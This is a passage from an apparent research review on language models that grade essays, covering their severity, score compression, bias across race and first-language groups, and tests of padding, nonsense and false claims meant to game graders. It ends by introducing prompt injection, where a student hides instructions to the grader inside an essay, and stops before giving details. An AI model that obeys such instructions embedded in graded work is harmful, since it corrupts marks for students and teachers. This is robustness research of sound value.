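All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and most severe were 219 points apart on the same essays. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored essays 147 points too low, which someone choosing a grader by its correlation might not notice.

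The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice work, so they may be too generous. Two trained readers scored each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. Every model scored all four English sets lower than those readers did, and the gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15 to 33% of the scale. The models' ranking by severity changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, so a model's severity on one test is a poor predictor of its severity on another.

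Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that made this switch between two year groups would see marks fall sharply even if the students wrote equally well. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. During the study, the platform also cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4.

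Marking errors matter most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed with human markers but failed with Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed with Nova Lite after failing with human markers. If the human scores were right, Nova Lite still got about a quarter of pass-or-fail decisions wrong.

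Sunkavalli also tested for a halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of an essay influences the separate scores for grammar, argument and so on. His first comparison suggested that the models were at least as prone to it as trained readers, but the models and readers had scored different essays on different criteria. When he used the same essays and criteria for both, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two readers. He regards the question as open. Asking the models for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

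Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) also treated language models as raters in a smaller comparison of ten models, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*. They got the best results from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but declined to rank the models because their sample was small. Developers have since replaced those three models.

### Which features the models rewarded

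To see what the marks depended on, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. The human marks correlated reliably with five features, and the averaged machine marks with 20. The researchers condensed the features into six broader measures. Together with the student's university, these explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks, but 32 to 36.5% in each model's marks.

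Both staff and models tended to give higher marks to work that was longer and contained more information, and to work with a richer vocabulary. A measure of sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the staff's marks.

Part of the difference comes from luck in the human marks, which no feature of the text can predict. If marks from two members of staff would correlate at only 0.5, marks without that luck would be about 22% predictable (11.1 ÷ 0.5). This is still well below the figure for any of the models, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The pattern also varied between universities. At Manchester Met, 29 of the 33 features were more closely related to the machine marks than to the human ones, compared with 27 at Cambridge and only 14 at Nottingham.

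These correlations don't show that the models gave higher marks because of long sentences. Students who understand the subject well may also write more complex prose, and a model could be responding to their understanding. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the sentences and keep the content the same.

The older research suggests that a machine will give too much credit for length, but one study suggests the opposite for language models. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT and three Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. Compared with human readers, the models gave higher scores to short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and lower scores to long, well-developed essays with minor mistakes in spelling or punctuation.

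Compressing scores towards the middle of the scale could by itself produce much of this result. Short essays usually get low human scores and long ones high scores, so a model that compresses scores will overrate short essays even if it ignores length. Perelman argues that readers give too much credit for length when they are short of time. If they do, a model that gives length less credit may score essays more accurately in this respect, but it will agree less with the readers.

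The reversal is clearer for language errors. The experts who reviewed e-rater's GRE scores thought it too lenient on errors, while Kucia and colleagues found that open-weight models scored grammar and conventions more harshly than human readers did. A very small number of human-scored essays was often enough to detect this harshness. Detecting any consistent bias in scores for broader qualities, such as content and organisation, usually took far more essays.

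### Models that matched human readers

The programs in the 2012 competition had learned from thousands of marked essays, which gave them a large advantage over models that work from a prompt alone. The median program had a QWK of 0.78 on set 1 and 0.77 on set 7. Mathew and colleagues gave essays from the same sets to their six models, and none had a QWK above 0.30. The 2012 programs had an easier target, but this explains little of the gap, because the QWK between two readers was 0.72 on both sets. Newer models did not do consistently better, and GPT-5 mini had a QWK of only 0.12 to 0.17 on these sets.

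The strongest result for machines comes from models trained this way. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained versions of CamemBERT, a French language model far smaller than a chatbot, on about 27,000 essays from an official test of French as a foreign language. The test places candidates on the six levels of the European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native mastery. The final comparison used 961 new essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people, so chance had very little effect on the reference level.

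| Compared with the level from many raters | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 67% | 0.92 |
| One randomly chosen rater | 59% | 0.88 |
| Another randomly chosen rater | 65% | 0.89 |

The model did better than the individual raters, even though they had a slight advantage because their own scores had helped set the reference level. This is much stronger evidence than agreement with one or two readers.

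Prompted models have also matched people on narrower tasks. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, each marked by two to five people. The researchers replaced one rater with a model and checked whether the group's agreement fell. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 of 103 criteria. Most of these criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer named the most likely diagnosis, which are easier than judging a whole essay. The researchers also chose from about 50 or more combinations on each task, so some of the best ones may have done well by luck.

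### The divergence prediction for essays

According to the divergence prediction, models with good average agreement will still differ from experts in systematic ways. Most of the prompted models here can't be used to test this, because their average agreement is poor. The compression at Manchester Met, for example, is a serious fault, but the model's QWK of 0.33 already made it unsuitable for marking there.

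The fairest tests of the prediction are the two cases in which a prompted model ranked work about as well as a person, and both support it. GPT did so at Cambridge, where its marks were compressed and averaged 2.6 too low. On set 8 of the American essays, the best model in Sunkavalli's study correlated with one reader at 0.69, while the two readers correlated with each other at 0.62. All 11 models still marked that set too severely, by 1% to 25% of the scale.

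Qwen3 32B, the model that was only 1% too severe, comes closest to being an exception. Its typical error on set 8 was slightly smaller than the difference between the two readers. On set 7, however, it scored essays too low by almost a third of the scale, so a teacher could not have assumed that a model that did well on one task would do well on another.

Essay scoring research also predicts that models will reward fluent prose where an expert looks for argument or evidence. None of these studies tests that directly. The harsh scores for grammar suggest that open-weight models punish clumsy prose, which would have a similar effect, but the weaker biases on content and organisation count somewhat against the prediction. A proper test would need several experts to give each essay a separate score for argument, so that researchers could compare the model's disagreements with the experts to those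 among the experts themselves. It would also need current models, since those in the university study date from March 2026 or earlier.

The French model's results come closest to refuting the prediction. On the essays used to train and check it, the model tended to place candidates too high if they were at B2 or below and too low if they were at C1 or C2. Some of this may be luck in the human scores, since those essays had only two or three raters each and the model did much better at C2 on the essays with many raters. But Wilkens and colleagues found a pattern in its mistakes. It relied heavily on spelling and vocabulary errors, and it placed some essays at A1 that humans had placed two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. It also badly misjudged an essay that a native speaker could read easily but whose writer had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard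 problem.

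## GPT-4o's scores for students of different races and first languages

ETS found e-rater's errors on essays from mainland China by comparing its average score for each group with the average from human readers. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) of ETS ran the same check on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. They had it score essays by American school students on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave it the readers' scoring guide but no scored examples and no information about the writers.

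The Hechinger Report published figures from a draft of the study. Across 13,121 essays, the human readers' average score was 3.7 and GPT-4o's was 2.8. The readers gave a 6 to 732 essays, and GPT-4o gave a 6 to three. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the readers and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 each for white, Black and Hispanic students. "Clearly, this doesn't seem fair," Johnson and Zhang wrote of the larger gap for Asian Americans, though they did not know its cause.

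### What a grader that ignores race would do

Asian Americans were also the strongest writers in the sample, and the article's author, Jill Barshay, wondered whether that was the reason. This is plausible because any group that writes better on average loses more points to compression.

Two pairs of averages are enough to show how this could work. Between all students and Asian Americans, the readers' average rises by 0.6 (from 3.7 to 4.3) and GPT-4o's by 0.4 (from 2.8 to 3.2). GPT-4o's score therefore rises by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67 points, for each point from the readers:

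$$\text{machine score} = 2.8 + 0.67 \times (\text{human score} - 3.7)$$

| Group's average from readers | Average under this rule | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The rule does not use race, yet it produces all of the extra loss for Asian Americans. This is only an illustration, because a straight line fits any two points.

The rule fits the other groups less well, though this test is rough. A commenter on the article calculated that GPT-4o's average was 73% of the human average for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. If each group lost 0.9 points, the human averages were about 3.3 and 3.9. The rule then predicts a loss of 0.8 for Black and Hispanic students and 1.0 for white students, but the reported losses were about the same for both groups.

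Rounding could account for some of that difference. The missing 6s could account for more, since a grader that lowers most scores by a similar amount, but the highest scores by more, would lower the average most for the group with the most 6s. But GPT-4o may also have scored Black and Hispanic students slightly lower than white students whose essays were equally good. Group averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

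### Comparing students with equal human scores

A better test is to compare GPT-4o's average score for Asian Americans with its average for everyone else among essays that readers gave the same score, such as a 5, and to repeat this for every other score. If the extra loss disappears, compression explains it. If it remains, GPT-4o is responding to something else that differs between the groups, which could be race or a style of writing that is more common in one group.

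As with the university marks, luck in the human scores complicates this comparison. When an Asian American student gets a 4, in a group that averages 4.3, the essay is probably slightly better than its score. When a student from a group that averages 3.7 gets a 4, the essay is probably slightly worse. A perfectly fair grader would notice, and would give the first student a higher mark. If $r$ is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real differences between essays, the expected lead is roughly

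$$(1-r)\times(\text{difference between the groups' human averages})$$

The ETS essays come from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays from grades 6 to 12. Researchers often use it to test fairness because it records the writers' race, sex and other characteristics. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) reports a QWK of 0.745 between two readers of PERSUADE essays. If we take that as $r$ for one reader, $r$ for the average of two is about 0.85. A fair grader should then score Asian Americans 0.09 to 0.15 points higher than other students with the same human score, so a gap of exactly zero would mean a small penalty for Asian Americans.

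Kwako and Ormerod made this comparison for XLNet, a 2019 language model that they trained on PERSUADE scores. They weighted the essays so that the compared groups had the same human scores. XLNet's scores agreed very well with the readers' scores (QWK of 0.86 on 10,356 new essays). The last column of the table is the formula above applied to the groups' human averages, assuming a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

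| Comparison | Difference in human averages (points) | XLNet's difference at equal human scores (standard deviations) | Difference expected from a fair grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls v. boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Black v. white | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 to −0.07 |
| Hispanic v. white | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Asian v. white | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Low-income v. other students | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.16 |
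| English learners v. others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.15 |

Kwako and Ormerod concluded that XLNet slightly magnified the existing differences between groups. The gaps for girls and for Black students were statistically significant, but a fair grader would have produced gaps of nearly the same size, so they are weak evidence of bias. The clearest exception is the result for Asian students, whom XLNet scored a little higher than expected and GPT-4o scored lower than expected.

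In an ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) also found little difference between groups. They trained DeBERTa, another small language model, on PERSUADE essays and tested it on about 2,000 others. It scored every racial group 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations too high. These errors exceed the usual limit of 0.10 for groups, but they differed by at most 0.03 between groups.

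### Are the human scores fair?

These comparisons treat the readers' scores as correct for every group. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) tried to find out why students from richer families score 0.67 points higher (out of 6) on persuasive essays. They had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its arguments. They also built two statistical models of the human scores, one from richer students' essays and one from poorer students', and used both to score the same texts.

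An estimated 69% of the gap was due to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how readers scored the two groups. That 5% is only about 0.03 points, which suggests the readers applied nearly the same standard to both groups. These estimates assume that the rewrites didn't change the content, and that content and style contribute separately to the score.

A machine could widen the gap between richer and poorer students without any information about them. Style accounts for about 0.17 points of the gap, so a grader that gave style twice the weight readers give it would add another 0.17 points.

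### GPT-4o with marked examples

The gap for Asian students did not reappear in a later test that gave GPT-4o more guidance. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) used essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays. Their organisation, the Learning Agency, had helped to build it. They chose about 5,200 essays that had never been public, so the scores could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. The prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that received that score.

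GPT-4o still compressed the scores, giving too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. But its average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the readers' average. For most other groups the difference was significant, though Burleigh and colleagues rated all the differences small or negligible.

This fits the compression explanation. GPT-4o's prompt stated that only 0.61% of essays got a 6, or about 32 in a sample of this size. In the ETS sample the figure was 5.6%, so never giving a 6 could distort the scores much more there. The examples and percentages in the prompt may also have made GPT-4o less severe, and the two studies can't show which change mattered.

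The largest gap in GPT-4o's scores was between Asian and Black students, at 0.71 standard deviations. Burleigh and colleagues note that the readers' scores differed in the same direction. They recommend comparing students whose work is equally good, which they did not do.

They also used a lenient standard, counting a gap as practically important only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, five times that limit. The study is therefore good evidence against a large racial gap but provides little evidence on whether there is a gap of 0.1 or 0.2.

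### Children who are learning English

Results for younger pupils were mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three language models with the current version of Page's Project Essay Grade (PEG), which now combines more than 800 features with deep learning. Pupils in grades 3 and 4 wrote the 541 essays in 2018, explaining why national parks matter or how crabs live. About two-fifths of the pupils were learning English as an additional language.

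The table shows agreement with the first human reader. Each language model had the rubric, a description of the age group and five marked essays.

| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Every scorer agreed less with the reader on English learners' essays, as measured by QWK. QWK falls whether marks are too high or too low, so the lower agreement alone doesn't show that any scorer marked these students too low.

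Huang and Wilson therefore measured the errors directly, using scores on a scale of 6 to 30. PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for English learners than for other pupils. The language models' errors were slightly smaller for English learners, but these differences could be due to chance.

The order changed when the researchers compared pupils with the same human score. Whether a pupil was an English learner explained an extra 0.9 to 1.6% of the variation for the three language models and 0.6% for PEG, which was not significant. With two-fifths of the pupils in one group, 1% corresponds to a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations in whatever the researchers were predicting, so the effect is not trivial. But these percentages don't show which group the difference favors, and the gap between the language models and PEG is small.

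### First languages on the TOEFL

The best evidence of a gap between language groups comes from Gayed (2026), *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, which used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model that an earlier project had trained to grade using 480 marked essays. The model scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. None of the essay questions had appeared in its training.

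The public version of these essays gives only a low, medium or high band from the human readers. Gemma chose the same band for 78% of essays, with a QWK of 0.70, so it just met the usual minimum. Gayed then looked at Gemma's more detailed scores, on a scale of 0 to 5, for essays in the same human band. This table shows how far each language group was above or below the average for its band:

| First language | Gemma's score relative to the band average (standard deviations) |
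|---|---|
| German | +0.55 |
| French | +0.32 |
| Hindi | +0.29 |
| Spanish | +0.11 |
| Italian, Turkish | −0.01 |
| Telugu | −0.10 |
| Chinese | −0.23 |
| Arabic | −0.24 |
| Japanese, Korean | −0.34 |

The order was nearly the same in all three bands, so compression can't be the cause. Gemma moved 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of the four European languages to a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

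The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain the pattern either. Chinese speakers wrote more of them than any other group, but Gemma still scored Chinese speakers low. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers, but their scores fell on opposite sides of the average.

Gayed leaves open whether Gemma was wrong. A band covers a range of scores, and German speakers whose essays are in the high band may really be nearer the top of it. The number of essays in each band allows a rough estimate of this effect, if each group's scores follow a bell curve:

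| Human band | Gemma's gap, European over East Asian languages (points) | Gap that the width of the band would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Luck in the human scores would increase the figures in the last column. By the same estimate, the European groups averaged about half a point higher overall. If 80% of the variation in human scores is real, a fair grader would score European writers about 0.1 points higher than East Asian writers with the same human scores. Together, the two effects could explain about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. The rest looks like a real disagreement between Gemma and the readers, though only the original detailed scores could confirm this.

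GPT-3.5 made a similar error on German speakers in a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed describes. They trained the model on essays from the same collection and tested it on 880 others by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It scored all four groups higher than the human readers did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. Since two unrelated models made the same kind of error, the cause probably lies in the essays or their human scores. For instance, the readers could have been unusually strict with German speakers.

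### Tests that found no gap

Wilkens and colleagues checked whether the errors of the French model that outperformed individual raters, and those of seven related models, varied with the candidate's usual language, gender or type of task. They found no bias in the full collection of 27,683 essays or in the 961 essays with many raters. They found some bias by language only among the 791 essays on which two human raters had differed by two levels, where the human scores used as the standard are least reliable.

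This result may not contradict Gayed's. Wilkens and colleagues balanced their essays by language, with separate groups for English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Kabyle, Portuguese and Russian, and one group for all other languages. If the fairness test used the same groups, averaging could have hidden an error in scoring Chinese or Korean speakers, as it could have in the GMAT study.

A 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues also found that the bias of a prompted model, GPT-4, did not vary significantly by gender or first language, according to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025).

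### Guessing who wrote an essay

A model might also treat groups differently because it recognises them. Yang and colleagues tested this on 5,592 PERSUADE essays. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, guessed the writer's gender, and scored the essay.

GPT-4o predicted the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, and about 92% of those predictions were correct. It predicted language background for nearly every writer and was right 82% of the time, which Yang and colleagues considered good. Labeling every writer a native speaker would have been more accurate, because 90% of them were. GPT-4o did better than that on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

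The researchers divided the essays by whether the guess was right. GPT-4o's scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when the guess was right, and 0.04 points smaller when it was wrong or uncertain. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model is more biased when it recognises a writer's background. They found almost no gender bias either way.

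The language result has a simpler explanation. GPT-4o is most likely to correctly identify non-native writers who make obvious mistakes in English and native writers who are fluent. Looking only at essays where it guessed correctly therefore compares the most error-filled non-native writing with the most fluent native writing. A grader that handles such errors badly would show the same pattern even if it couldn't tell which writers were native speakers.

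Kwako and Ormerod's results also count against recognition as the cause. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether the features XLNet had learned for scoring could be used to identify English learners. On the distance-learning topic, the features identified them well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance level, and XLNet scored English learners 0.28 standard deviations lower than other students with equal human scores. On an essay about a supposed face on Mars, the kappa was 0, but the gap was slightly larger, at 0.33. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, so these results only hint that the size of the gap is unrelated to how well the features identify English learners.

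Race seems harder to detect than language background. Badola and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays by students of the same race and with the same score, and asked them to infer the race from five categories and write new essays in the same style. The models labeled about a third of the new essays with the correct race, compared with about a fifth expected from random guessing. A model that does so poorly with five essays is unlikely to identify a writer's race reliably from one, so a racial stereotype is a less likely cause of the Asian American gap in ETS's study.

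A direct test would give a model the same essay twice, with a different description of the writer each time. Burleigh and colleagues mention a study that did something similar, in which ChatGPT scored students higher when the prompt described them as Black or white than when it described them as Hispanic or gave no race. That reaction to the label can't explain ETS's results, because Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no labels.

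### The subgroup prediction for essays

The gaps in these studies are mostly smaller than e-rater's largest one, and some run the other way:

| Scorer | Writers | Error relative to human scores |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater, GRE issue essays from 2009–10 | Mainland China | 0.68 standard deviations too high |
| E-rater, the same essays | African American | 0.09 too low |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Asian American, compared with other students | About 0.2 lower, before allowing for compression |
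| XLNet, 2024 | Black, compared with white students with equal scores | 0.07 lower |
| Gemma 3, 2026 | East Asian, compared with European languages in the same band | About 0.2 to 0.4 lower, before allowing for the width of the bands |

The most informative result is on the TOEFL, where e-rater tended to score candidates from China and Korea too high, but Gemma scores Chinese and Korean speakers lower than others in the same band. Differences in what the two scorers reward could explain this. E-rater weighted organisation heavily, and Asian candidates did well on it, while several open-weight language models have been harsh on grammar, where those candidates did worse. Nobody has tested whether grammar explains Gemma's lower scores for these writers. Correcting the errors in their essays and having Gemma score them again would help to settle it.

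The evidence on first languages moderately supports the subgroup prediction. Gemma's errors run in both directions, and the width of the bands and luck in the human scores probably don't account for all of them. But because of the reversal, a school can't use e-rater's record to predict which students a language model will underrate.

The prediction has weaker support for race. No racial gap in XLNet's results exceeded 0.10 standard deviations across all topics, which counts against the prediction for that model. GPT-4o's extra loss for Asian Americans is larger, but compression could explain most or all of it. Compression would still harm those students, for example by giving a strong writer a 3 instead of a 5. The remedy would differ, though, because a school could reduce the gap by correcting the scale for everyone, without finding out any student's race.

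None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Gayed's is the most recent test of a general-purpose model, but it used Gemma 3, which dates from 2025. The prompted models are older than the ones that marked coursework at the three British universities, and the British study did not report marks by race or first language.

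## Padding, nonsense and hidden instructions in work graded by language models

The students in those fairness studies had no reason to trick the grader, whereas the gaming prediction is about people who do. The tricks that worked on e-rater were repeated paragraphs, padding, rare words and nonsense generated by BABEL.

### The first neural scorers

In the 2010s, researchers began to build essay scorers from neural networks, which learn their own features from marked essays. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four of these, along with EASE, an open-source program that works from a list of features as e-rater does. They used essays from the 2012 competition and altered them, for example by repeating or shuffling sentences or by adding song lyrics, politicians' speeches or false statements. They also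 had each program score BABEL essays. In this table, 0% is the lowest possible score and 100% the highest, averaged over the competition's eight sets:

| Scorer | How it works | Average score for BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Neural network that tracks how a text flows | 34% |
| LSTM-MoT | Neural network that reads the words in order | 45% |
| EASE | List of features | 65% |
| Memory-Nets | Neural network that compares an essay with stored examples | 81% |
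| BERT-based scorer | Language model combined with a list of features | 92% |

The most surprising result is that the BERT-based scorer gave BABEL essays higher scores on average than any of the other scorers did. BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents each word in the context of the words around it, so it should be better than e-rater at detecting sentences that make no sense. The scorer's developers had also designed it to resist two tricks, shuffled paragraphs and essays on the wrong question.

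The programs differed just as much on the altered essays. EASE raised the scores of about four in five, while LSTM-MoT raised the scores of fewer than one in ten.

### The old tricks on a GPT-5 grader

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports the most direct test on a recent language model. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the exam they studied. The exam describes an awkward situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and asks students what they would do. Answers average 54 words.

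Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check each answer for behaviour the question is meant to assess, such as suggesting a way to settle the disagreement. A regression then turns these judgments into a score from 1 to 5. The company developed the system with 26,571 answers that trained people had marked. Spelling and style are not supposed to affect the score.

Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and compared the scores before and after, much as Higgins and Heilman had proposed in 2014:

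| Alteration | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.29 |
| Added sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 3.09 | −0.02 |
| Added sentence restating the situation | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | +0.17 |
| Longer words throughout | 3.22 | +0.11 |
| About half of the characters changed at random | 1.70 | −1.41 |
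| Answer to another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.73 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.42 |

Repetition was the trick that worked best on e-rater in 2001, but it now lowers scores from some automated scorers. Restating the situation made answers 77% longer and barely raised their scores. However, in a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi, cited by Walsh and Ivan, repeating the answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The scorer in that study used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind both BERT and chatbots.

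The stock phrase had a small effect on average, but it reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that it helped weak answers most. Walsh and Ivan point out that the phrase's content is relevant, so a human reader might also give it some credit. They tried only one phrase and recommend testing more, alone and in combination.

Off-topic answers lost many points, but perhaps not enough to deter the weakest candidates from using them. Answers to the wrong question about the same skill averaged 2.38, while 150 of the 545 original answers had scored 2.2 or less. A candidate who expects to score that low might gain by memorising a good answer about teamwork and using it for every teamwork question.

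These results come from one system and very short answers. They also provide little evidence about rare words in essays, because this test gives no credit for style, which a writing test has to reward.

### Why a language model should notice nonsense

The 2014 version of e-rater had no feature that measured whether the words made sense together. A language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, so it has to learn which words and ideas belong together. "Scrofulous contradiction" is an unlikely phrase in almost any context, and a repeated paragraph adds nothing. If the marking criteria include a clear argument, the model has the information it needs to recognise that a BABEL essay lacks one.

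The BERT-based scorer shows that having this information isn't enough. Its developers fitted it to the marks of real essays, nearly all of which make sense. Like e-rater, it couldn't learn from such essays how many marks to take off for nonsense. A prompted model takes its criteria from the rubric, so it may avoid this problem. A model trained further on marked essays, such as the French one that did better than individual human raters, could still have it.

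No published study appears to have given BABEL essays, or essays with shuffled sentences, to language models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 models gave low scores to scrambled letters and off-topic answers, so they would probably do the same with BABEL essays. The experiment would be cheap because it needs no human marks.

### Fluent padding

Sentences that make sense but add nothing are harder to detect than nonsense. The evidence on such sentences is less direct, and some of it is reassuring.

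Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models, including recent ones such as GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4, score 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores but only 0.42 with the typical model's scores. On a six-point scale, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

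Kucia and colleagues found a similar difference for Llama 3.1 70B. Its scores for American school essays had a correlation of 0.47 with length, compared with 0.71 for human scores. On essays by English learners, though, the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human readers were.

Length is therefore a much weaker predictor of these models' grading than it was of e-rater's. A correlation of 0.42 means that length predicts about 18% of the variation in how the models rank essays, compared with about 60% of the variation in e-rater's scores.

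This doesn't show that the models see through padding. The typical model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores. If a model followed the human scores but made errors that had nothing to do with length, its correlation with length would be

$$0.53 \times 0.73 \approx 0.39$$

This is close to the actual 0.42, so the models' general disagreement with human readers is enough to explain the low figure. The pupils also weren't trying to pad their essays.

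*Judging the Judges*, a study of language models that compare two answers, did test padding. It used 50 pairs in which one version had added filler, though the answers were not student work. On the study's index, a positive number means that the model preferred the longer version:

| Model | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
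| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

With so few pairs, chance could explain the last two figures, but the first two are too large for that. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also tried more elaborate prompts to reduce bias, but with two of them GPT-4o preferred the padded version, at +0.26 and +0.28. Every model could easily tell when an answer was incomplete, choosing the complete version over one that had been cut short at least 88% of the time.

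Choosing between two versions is different from marking one essay, and all five models are now old. We don't know how much padding would raise an essay's mark if one of the leading models of late 2026 graded it.

### How better agreement can bring padding back

Rangel and Davalos also looked for a way to bring the models' scores closer to human ones. They found that a formula using only essay length, adjusted with 100 human-scored essays, had a QWK of 0.69, higher than any of the 18 models. Combining length with the average score from the three best models raised this to 0.76, about the same as the agreement between two human readers. One version of the combined formula was

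$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39\,\ln(\text{number of words})$$

where $m$ is the average of the three models' scores. The final score is 3 if $s$ is between 2.52 and 3.43, and 4 if it is between 3.43 and 4.08.

Suppose all three models give a 305-word essay a 3. Then $s$ is about 2.75, and the essay gets a 3. If the student pastes the essay a second time and the models don't change their scores, $s$ rises to about 3.7 and the essay gets a 4. To cancel the gain, the models would have to lower their scores by about 1.7 points (1.39 × ln 2 ÷ 0.57).

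Rangel and Davalos's formula gives credit for length regardless of content, which is the weakness that people exploited in e-rater. They did not test it on padded essays. A school that chose its grader by QWK would prefer this formula to the models alone, and its students would find the formula easier to game.

### Confident but false claims

E-rater had no feature that measured whether claims were true, so a false claim did not lower an essay's score. Kabra and colleagues added false statements to essays, and two of the older scorers they tested, EASE and Memory-Nets, gave about half of those essays higher scores than before.

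Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to score altered essays. False statements lowered the scores by 24% on average, while true but irrelevant statements lowered them by 29%. The readers may therefore have objected more to the irrelevance than to the falsehood, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The evidence on newer models is about their comments rather than their scores. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (*Beyond Score Accuracy*, 2026) analysed 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. A teacher and three inexpensive language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) had each given every answer a mark out of 10 and a comment.

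| Comments that pointed out a misconception | Teacher | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 15% | 5–7% |
| Answers that the teacher marked 0 to 2 | 31.5% | 5–7% |

The models were much more likely to mention what an answer had left out, or to suggest an improvement. Zhao and colleagues compare this to working through a checklist. If the models also assign marks this way, a student who confidently uses all the expected terms could misunderstand them without losing marks.

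There are reasons to doubt that the marks work this way. The models' marks correlated at about 0.8 with the teacher's, and a model can take off marks for an error without naming it in its comments. Zhao and colleagues also identified misconceptions by searching the comments for words such as "incorrect". The teacher's comments were more than twice as long as the models', so they had more chances to include such a word.

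A proper test would make one claim in a sound essay false, leave the rest unchanged, and compare how many marks a model and experts each deduct. No such test of recent models seems to exist.

### Instructions to the grader

Prompt injection is the only trick here that could not have worked on e-rater. A language model follows instructions written in plain language, so teachers can set the marking criteria that way, but the model may also follow instructions that a student puts in an essay.

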